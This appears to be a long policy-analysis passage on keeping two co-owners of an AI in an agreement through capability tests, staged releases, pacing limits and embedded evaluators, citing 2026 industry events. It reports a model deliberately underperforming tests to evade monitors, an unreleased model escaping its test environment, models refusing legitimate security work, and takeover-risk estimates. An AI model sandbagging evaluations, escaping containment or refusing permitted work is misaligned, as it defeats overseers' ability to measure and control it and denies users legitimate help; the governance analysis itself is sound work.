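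A single index can also mislead the parties about which of them is gaining power. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Lee gives Fable 167 and Astra 164. If software engineering matters most for building the next model, a party with Fable may be gaining power even though its model looks weaker overall.

So A and B probably need a general index to track the overall pace, and threshold tests for the few abilities that could suddenly change their relationship. They can identify those abilities by asking what B still needs A for. Examples might include maintaining the computers without A's engineers and training a successor without A's data. They should agree on the tests before signing, since B will have less reason to add a test once it expects to pass it.

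### Models that only one party can see

AI developers often use new models themselves before releasing them. B's outside option depends on the best model B can use, even if no one else has seen it. If the parties measure only released models, B could therefore appear to be keeping to the agreed pace when it is not.

Anthropic finished training three such models in 2026, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put its acceleration at 1.7 times. METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained. Including these models changes the shape of the progress curve more than it changes the estimate. The blogger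 thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is another example. It is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and thezvi notes that the company had been using it internally. A partner who watched only releases would have learned about this ability on 17 November, after OpenAI's staff had started to benefit from it.

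B's own estimates are a poor substitute for testing these models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

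Outside checks are difficult too, because the evidence that would reassure a partner may also help it catch up. METR could produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) only because Anthropic opened its internal data to METR. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A and B could embed outside evaluators who see everything but report only the readings that the agreement requires, though A would still have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

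The checks also have to be frequent. Anthropic probably completed two training runs while METR was there, from 12 August to 29 October. If B worked at the same speed, a yearly audit would be too infrequent to be useful. The agreement should require a test after every large training run, before B puts the new model to work, and it should cover models that B uses only to build other models.

### Leaving a margin for what A cannot see

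The possibility of hidden progress can end an agreement even if nobody has hidden anything. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how this happens between states. It starts from the observation that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. In the paper's model, peace holds if the other side can see these investments perfectly, because the risk of a preventive war deters a state from beginning a dangerous build-up.

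If a state can hide an investment, it may be tempted to finish it in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive proof of a build-up.

B's next training run is an investment of this kind. If A can see it early enough to leave before the model is ready, B has a good reason not to start a run that would push A past the limit. This is the best argument for monitoring training compute, even though compute is a weak measure of capability. If A cannot see the runs and never leaves on suspicion alone, B can train whatever it wants. A therefore has to be willing to leave on doubtful evidence, and will sometimes leave when B has done nothing wrong.

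Uncertainty does not always make matters worse. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but that the usual models, which assume states know about these shifts in advance, predict too many wars. The two results seem compatible. If neither party knows how good the next model will be, A might reasonably wait and see, but it has less reason to be patient if B knows and A does not.

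Debs and Monteiro's argument implies a safe margin, though they did not derive one. The agreed pace should be slow enough that A prefers to stay in the agreement even if it assumes the worst that the evidence allows. The planned fall in A's power, the largest further fall B could cause without being detected, and the measurement error should add up to less than the limit.

Suppose the parties can estimate the fall in A's power to within 0.03, and B could use a new model for three months before A found out. If the planned fall is *s* a year, three hidden months at the same pace add *s*/4. The one-year limit then requires:

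*s* + *s*/4 + 0.03 ≤ 0.15

This allows a planned fall of at most 0.096 a year, about a third less than the yearly limit. The limit of 0.27 over three years is stricter and lowers the maximum to about 0.07 a year. With perfect information, the parties could have planned for almost 0.09. The schedule of five yearly falls of 0.06 still passes. But if B could hide a whole year's progress instead of three months', the first year's fall would equal the yearly limit of 0.15.

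## Releasing new capabilities in stages

After B's engineers finish a new model, A and B still have to decide who may use it, for what, and starting when. AI companies have released models in stages since 2019, mainly to prevent misuse. Their experience shows how staged release works in practice, but none of them was trying to keep a partner in an agreement.

### The choices in a staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already built a model the same size as the full one and published it in August.

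Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release at OpenAI, later arranged the options on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At the closed end, only the developer can use the system. The options in between, from most to least closed, are gradual release, use through the developer's own website, use through an interface that other programs can call, and a download that people can run on their own computers. At the open end, the developer also publishes the training data and code. As a system becomes more open, more people can benefit from it and examine it, but the developer has less control over how they use it.

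A developer that releases a system in stages has to work out who gets access first, which functions to hold back, how long each stage lasts, what evidence it needs before starting the next one, and whether it can reverse a stage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but could not reverse any of them, because people had downloaded each version. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can switch off access, but it can't take back the code people have written with the model or what they have learned from it about software flaws.

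A stage can end on a fixed date or when the evidence meets a condition. A fixed date lets everyone plan, but it arrives even if the tests have gone badly. A condition avoids this problem but lets whoever judges the evidence delay the next stage. Test results can also mislead. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Each stage should therefore last long enough for evaluators to see how people use the model in practice.

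### Three restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at the start of April 2026 but kept it from the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report what it learned, according to CryptoPotato's *Inside Claude Mythos Preview*. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

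In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said it would release the model widely only after it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse. In August, it added the successor, Mythos 5, to its product Claude Security and said partners' security tools would follow (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

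Anthropic expected other companies to build models with comparable cyber abilities within six to twelve months. But by early May, tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). So Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may have lasted only about a month, although OpenAI also limited the cyber version of its model to vetted defenders.

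OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's ordinary functions much faster than its most dangerous ones. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in the model. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, a model crosses it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards before the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of jailbreaks, which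 are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and promised paying subscribers access over the following days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon apologised for a "messy rollout", and the company compensated subscribers for each day they waited, according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports that subscribers on the $20 plan began to get access within days, while free users got none.

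OpenAI gave the strongest cyber functions first to a small group of testers and planned to give them later to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Capabilities can differ greatly between such tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for the previous generation. The general model completed 1.5 per cent of the requests that defenders usually make, and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. TechRadar could not verify these figures.

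On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work, and promised it to the other approved Red customers in the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker rated high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

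Google's restricted stage was much shorter. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and first gave access to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme. It vetted each organisation, admitted only approved teams, and forbade them to resell or share their access, as Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains. Google gave no date for a public release. It would widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough, as Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.

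Google apparently reached that conclusion within 13 days. On 13 October it began to open Argon to paying subscribers, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, and developers also got access. Google was already using Argon itself. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, Google said Argon had increased the code submitted by its AI agents by more than 35 per cent and reduced rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, by nearly a third.

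### The case for releasing early and widely

People learn what a new system can do by using it, so earlier access lets them adapt sooner. Organisations outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software while the partners were finding 10,000. Staged access also gives a few companies the power to decide who gets protection first. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group of partners underrepresented industries such as power, water and healthcare.

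Restrictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. Many defenders found that AI models refused legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other models and remove the safeguards.

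The argument for waiting is that attackers can act faster than defenders. An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected computer. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI argued for equipping trusted defenders before attackers use such models at scale. The difference in speed seems a good reason to give defenders a short head start, especially if people could download the model, because the release could not then be reversed. It is a much weaker reason to hold back functions that help people write reports or analyse accounts. Restricting the dangerous functions separately, as OpenAI did with Astra, preserves most of the benefit of a wide release. The head start also loses much of its value once a rival releases a comparable model without similar limits.

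A wide release could help A in a way that the public debate hardly mentions. If anyone can download the new model, A can take it to another host, which improves A's outside option. Access through B's computers helps less, because B could end it. If a competitor sells a comparable model a month later, A can rent that one, so even a selfish B couldn't get very far ahead by keeping its own model to itself. (B would still have the machines and the staff.)

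### Why staging can weaken A

Staged release gives outsiders a system's capabilities gradually, but the company that built the system can use it from the start, as Google did with Argon. A longer restricted stage gives outsiders more time to prepare, but it also prolongs the company's exclusive access.

OpenAI limited its own use of Astra by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as its makers intend, before staff could use it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also described growing risks from developing and testing models internally. Such evaluations can delay internal use, but they were designed for safety and don't give a partner its own access.

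Suppose B finishes a model that would lower A's power from 0.60 to 0.56 if both parties started using it on the same day. To be careful, B first tries the model on its own projects for three months before giving A access. During that time, B finishes work that would otherwise have needed A's engineers, and A's power falls to 0.47. In the worked example, the most power A can lose over three months without leaving is about 0.11, so a fall of 0.13 is enough to make it leave.

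B may intend to give A full access in the fourth month, which might bring A's power back to 0.56. But B could demand new terms while A is at its weakest, so a temporary gap matters as much as a permanent one. A would therefore leave before the three months began.

A staged release can help keep A in the agreement only if both partners get access on the same terms. Each function has to become available to A and B on the same day, and B's engineers have to count as users from the day they finish the model. Otherwise, B could call its early use "testing" and get a head start without breaking any written rule.

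Misuse risk is a good reason to keep a function from the public, and sometimes from both partners. It justifies keeping a function from partner A alone only if A is more likely than partner B to have the model stolen or to misuse it. B may believe this about A sincerely, or because it is convenient. The parties should therefore agree on one security standard and have an outsider inspect both.

### A release schedule for A and B

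Suppose B's engineers will finish the next model on 4 January 2027. A and B could agree on the schedule below. Nobody has tried a schedule like it, and the figures for A's power are illustrative.

| Earliest date | Who may use the model | For what | Condition | Planned total fall in A's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | A joint test team, half from each party | Tests only | Starting the model requires keys from both A and B | 0 |
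| 1 March | 50 people from each party | Ordinary work | Evaluators have run the agreed tests, and both parties have passed the same security inspection | 0.01 |
| 3 May | All staff of both parties | Ordinary work | Two months of records show no forbidden use | 0.03 |
| 1 July | Customers of both parties | Ordinary work | The model resists misuse in tests by outsiders | 0.03 |
| 1 October | Equal numbers of approved staff from each party | Security work and building the next model, within the shared limit on pace | A has run a backup copy on neutral ground for a month without B's help | 0.06 |

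The total of 0.06 is the yearly fall in the worked example's five-year schedule, which passes even with the margin for hidden progress. The stages don't reduce this total, but they prevent B from getting a head start and give A time to respond if a stage reduces A's power more than planned.

Building the next model comes last because it could shift power most. By then A must be able to run its own backup copy, so that it does not depend on B's goodwill during the largest step. The backup copy makes theft more likely, so the neutral host should keep it encrypted and start it only for agreed tests or if the agreement breaks down.

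Outside evaluators paid by both parties should decide whether each condition has been met, and each stage should open for both parties or for neither. Neither party should have a veto, because A, as the declining party, has a reason to call every test inconclusive, and B has a reason to object to the backup test in September. If the evaluators have not decided within 60 days of the planned date, an arbitrator should decide.

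If one party fails the security inspection, both wait. To stop either from using a failed inspection as an excuse for delay, the wait should end after 60 days even if that party still hasn't passed. Its staff would then use the model only at a secure site that the evaluators run.

Even if A and B have the same access, B could benefit more because it has more engineers. They should keep dividing the computing time equally, as they agreed at the start. A might still need help to use its half well, and B could provide training as part of what it gives A in return for cooperating.

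The evaluators should be able to suspend a stage, but only for both parties at once. If B could suspend A's access alone, it could lock A out by citing safety. After a suspension, both parties would go back to the previous stage and, if necessary, the previous model. A suspension can't undo what B's engineers have learned, so each party should get a copy of any code, data or unfinished model the suspended work produced.

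### Signs that the schedule is failing

Each month, the evaluators should look for signs that access is no longer equal:

- B's computers are busy with work that the records do not explain, or B's staff have used a function before its date.
- The model refuses A's requests more often than B's. The evaluators can check this by sending the same 200 requests from an account at each company.
- B's work speeds up much more than A's after a stage opens. If B's engineers submit a third more code and A's submit no more than before, A may have the access but not the benefit.
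- B keeps asking for early access to repair or maintain the model, and the exceptions outlast the repairs.
- The date for A's backup test keeps slipping, while B finds reasons to start work on the next model anyway.
- A rival releases a comparable model. The restricted stages may then protect the public less than planned, while A and B still bear their costs.

If A starts renting computers elsewhere and moving its best engineers off the shared AI, it probably no longer trusts the schedule, even if every date has been met. The evaluators should then estimate A's power again, run the test from that date, and hold back the next stage for both parties until the schedule passes the test.

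## Setting a shared limit on the pace of development

The last stage of that release schedule lets both parties use the new model to build its successor, within a shared limit on pace. Without such a limit, B could finish the next model as fast as its engineers and computers allow. AI companies and researchers proposed several pacing rules in 2026, mainly to make AI safer, but nobody has tried them between the owners of a shared AI.

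### Making a new model wait

Anthropic does not let a new model help improve later ones until 14 days after the company finishes training it. This rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei admits that the wait is short, but argues that it prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor. Reece (2026) quotes the rule in *Today's AI safety posts* and thinks it would prevent this.

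Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on all frontier companies. The wait would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Both versions exempt safety work.

If the wait adds to the time needed to build one generation, its effect depends on how long a generation takes. The table uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

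| Time to build one generation | Extra time from a 14-day wait | Extra time from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 42% |
| 90 days | 16% | 83% |
| 30 days | 47% | 250% |

A fixed wait therefore slows development by a larger factor as recursive self-improvement speeds up. Suppose B can build a generation in 30 days and each one lowers A's power by 0.02. Without a wait, A loses about 0.24 in a year, more than the one-year limit of 0.15 in the worked example. With a 14-day wait, A loses 0.17, still too much. With a 75-day wait, A loses 0.07, which is within the limit even with the margin for hidden progress. But the wait limits only the number of generations, so if each one lowered A's power by 0.05, A would lose 0.17 a year even with the 75-day wait.

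The percentages in the table are also upper bounds, because B's engineers can keep using the previous model while they wait. By waiting two weeks, they lose only about five days if the new model would make their research 1.5 times as fast, and almost 13 days if it would make it ten times as fast. A company that already tests each model for two weeks before using it loses no time.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggest a much stricter version. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, a nine-month delay would leave B's researchers working with a model about 11 points below its best. If the rate of progress doubled, the gap would be about 22 points.

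This rule would also reverse B's head start in using new models, because customers could have a model for months before B used it to build another. Deciding what counts as AI research would be difficult. Repairing B's payroll software is ordinary work, but the same model might also repair the software B uses for training. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to tell the difference with some practice. They would like to exempt safety research and testing, but only if the exemptions don't make the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

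### Limiting computers, capability or risk

The rule that sets minimum shares of compute requires 70 per cent to go to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety work. This leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that work as researchers.

Lifland and colleagues would require publication because auditors would struggle to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety share to get ahead would then have to give the results of its own work to its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less useful. So Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, work out which details companies may withhold, and raise the share later.

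A and B could adapt this by reserving most of the computers for their ordinary projects and a further share for research that both can read. The weakness is that the remaining computers would yield more progress every year as methods improve. Lifland and colleagues expect that keeping this share constant would gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, although they would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater. Leicht (2026) adds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs seem fairly easy to game. For instance, B could design its customer service to produce training data for the next model.

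The AI Futures Project also considers a cap, which could rise over time, on the capability of any model that helps with AI research. Amodei's version goes further and would block the training or use of models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He proposes no figures and would leave them to an agency. For either version, evaluators have to test every internal model, including any that B may have trained to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest training such a model further on the tested tasks to bring out what it can do, and using AI auditors to look through the company's research for signs of such training.

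Their preferred long-term rule is a ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors, each with an employee's level of access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit.

Lifland and colleagues give an example in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and the rule could reduce this to 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. With three companies, they arrive at a risk ceiling of roughly 1 per cent a month for each. If the risks were independent, three companies at that ceiling would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months. Lifland and colleagues themselves call the threshold enormously high and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow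 a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk ceiling rewards a company for choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down, but it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A and B could instead ask their evaluators to estimate A's power rather than the risk of catastrophe. Capping that estimate would be the most direct limit, but probably also the one they would argue about most.

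| Rule | What it limits | How A and B could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | How soon a new model may help build the next | Records of training dates and of each model's use | It does not limit the size of each gain |
| Minimum age | How recent a model used in AI research may be | The same records | Somebody has to decide what counts as AI research |
| Shares of compute | The computers available for building better models | Auditors, measurements of the machines and shared results | Better methods get more from the same computers |
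| Capability cap | The strength of models used in AI research, or of all models | Tests of every internal model | The tests can be wrong, and B can game them |
| Risk ceiling | The estimated chance of a catastrophe | Several assessors with full access | Estimates depend on judgement |

The rules can work together. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional form, in which crossing a danger threshold would give companies a reason to move staff and computers from automated AI research to new applications or safety work. Leicht would combine, in sequence, limits on inputs, safety standards and direct limits on speed. For A and B, a waiting period seems the easiest rule to start with, because a date is harder to dispute than a test score. They would also need a cap, in case one generation is a very large step.

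### Equal limits with unequal effects

A rule that applies equally to both parties can still change which is stronger. Suppose B's best model scores 166 on the Epoch index, while the best model A could use outside the agreement scores 158. Both scores rise by 16 points a year, so A is six months behind.

If A and B now limit everyone's progress to 8 points a year, B will score 174 after a year and A will score 166. B is still 8 points ahead, but A needs a year to cover that distance. If A had been hiring engineers to catch up, the rule would prevent it from catching up and keep B's lead at 8 points.

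A fixed cap of 170 has the opposite effect. If both parties keep improving at the old pace until they reach the cap, B has to stop after three months, and A reaches it six months later. Suppose this lowers B's power from 0.70 to 0.50. B is now the declining party. With the discount rate and breakdown costs of the worked example, B would stay in the agreement only if it lost no more than about 0.13 over those nine months. Since it would lose 0.20, it would leave rather than let A catch up.

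A waiting period also narrows the gap if the faster party builds models more often. If B needs 30 days for a generation and A, working alone, would need 180, B completes six generations for each of A's. Adding a 75-day wait to each generation raises these times to 105 and 255 days, so B completes about 2.4 for each of A's.

A and B should therefore run the test in both directions before they adopt any rule. They could also limit the gap itself, for example by agreeing that neither will use a model more than 5 points stronger than the best one available to the other. When they share an AI, the simplest way for B to comply is to give A the stronger model.

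### What piles up under a limit

While a limit holds B back, B can still buy chips, collect data and think of better training methods. These unused means of progress are called an overhang, and they can cause a jump in capability when the limit ends.

Suppose B could lower A's power by 0.12 a year, but a pacing rule limits the fall to 0.06. After three years A's power is 0.42, and B could have lowered it by a further 0.18 without the rule. If the rule expires and B catches up within three months, A loses 0.18, more than the 0.12 or so it can bear. A would foresee this and leave before the rule expired. The pacing rule would have delayed the dangerous drop and perhaps made it larger.

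In one small real case, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The AI Futures Project is more worried about overhang in international agreements, which could last for years or decades. Lifland and colleagues call the idle chips "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress once an agreement dissolved. Their international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Judging by the name, the computers would be destroyed if the agreement broke down, which would make a breakdown worse for everyone.

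A and B have milder options. They can limit purchases of new chips as well as their use, or put additional chips on neutral ground, where starting them requires keys from both sides. Publishing new training methods to each other stops B from saving them up. The rule should also have no single end date. If the parties let the yearly fall rise from 0.06 to 0.09, A loses the same 0.18 over two years, for which the limit is about 0.25. (B could keep finding new methods during those two years, so a gradual end works best if the parties limit the stockpile too.)

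### Catching a secret breach

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Banking has a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

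Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-like access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI has also committed to giving evaluators this access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the companies have withheld some of what employee-like access promised, to protect their intellectual property.

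Lifland and colleagues describe stronger checks, such as devices on the network that show how a company divides its compute. They also suggest AI auditors, which could read confidential records, report whether the company had followed the rule, and then have their memories wiped. Such auditors might suit A and B, as long as A doesn't have to trust one that B's engineers trained.

Evaluators also need to know the plan in advance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The exemption for safety work has a similar problem, because the company decides which work qualifies. A and B should register the planned date and size of each training run with the evaluators months ahead, and let the evaluators decide which work is exempt.

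Detecting a violation helps A only if B loses what it gained. If B used a new model 20 days too early, the evaluators could give A a copy of everything B produced with it during that time and suspend B's research use for another 40 days. A fine would be a poor substitute, since B might gladly pay it for a lasting gain in power.

Checks on states would need to be stronger than checks on companies, because states can tamper with their own data centres and interfere with supply chains. Lifland and colleagues think an international limit would require checks built into hardware, including a way to refit computers so that they can run models but not train them. *AI 2040* also proposes making all AI research public. If governments had prepared none of this, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips at first.

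### Developers who stay outside

A limit on A and B does not bind C, a rival developer that never signed. If C is seven months behind and keeps its old pace while A and B slow to half theirs, C catches up after 14 months. A might welcome this, because it could rent C's model and would depend less on B. But A and B would both lose customers, and either might decide the limit was no longer worth keeping.

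The public argument over outsiders is mostly about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. One way to follow is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers can also wait for training data to become cheaper and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

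If much of C's progress comes from copying, C slows down when A and B do. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might preserve or even widen the lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. They add that slowing down while improving security could leave a larger lead in the end, since a developer has no lead over a rival that has stolen its model.

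These estimates rest on limited evidence, and copying may be getting harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said early evidence suggested new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expected attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, a slowdown will take less away from Chinese developers, because they will already be relying more on their own work.

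A and B could agree in advance that the limit rises for both once evaluators find that C is within, say, three months of the shared AI. The new limit should still pass the test for A's power. Otherwise, C's progress would allow B to take a step that drives A out. A and B could also invite C to join, although C will probably ask for better terms as it gets closer.

Lifland and colleagues also warn of "dark compute", meaning computers that the people monitoring an agreement don't know about. Governments can do the most about these before an agreement starts, by tracking where chips go.

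### When a limit looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a pact to develop products more slowly could look like one. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. The same month, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

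A and B have a better argument than most competitors for limiting the AI they own together, because joint owners have to decide how fast to develop their product. But a limit on the shared AI alone would leave B free to build a stronger model on its own. A useful rule also has to cover what each party develops separately, and it then starts to resemble a cartel. The parties should put the rule to the competition authorities before they sign, explain why it needs to cover separate work, and leave out anything about prices or customers.

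A law that imposes the limit on everyone would avoid most of this problem and would also bind outsiders in the same country. Companies can also slow down without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues note that if all the companies trusted the same risk assessments, each could slow a little in response to the others. They call this very fragile, because any one company could restart the race.

### Who wants a limit, and of what kind

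Fist and Khan reported in *should we pace ai self improvement* that by August, more than 1,300 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts had posted in support. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the tools to slow down but does not say when to use them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

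Amodei opposes a complete pause. In September he wrote that the idea had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before its release.
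- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its training, use or release.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Capability could not pass set thresholds unless safety had kept up.

OpenAI replied within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people in intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

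According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Reece says Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders with how far ahead of people it gets. A and B would care about both, because a slow rise with no upper limit could eventually leave A with nothing, while a high limit would still allow a sudden jump that stays below it.

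The Trump administration has encouraged some checks but has not set a limit on pace. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators, and he praised the government for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress may make an AI law more likely, but President Trump could veto it. Leicht describes David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, as sceptical about recursive self-improvement. Leicht expects Congress and the executive to consider limits soon, whether or not China agrees.

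Several critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe the call was genuine.

Others think the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone behind them. He also asked who would watch the regulator. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would be exempt at first. But the rules would apply to it in full just as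 it began to threaten the leaders, and a limit on everybody's pace could preserve their lead as it preserved B's. The criticism has some force even if Amodei's motives are entirely good.

### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI says this hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

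Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company said no incident had caused the delay and that it would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had moved from building more capable models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow.

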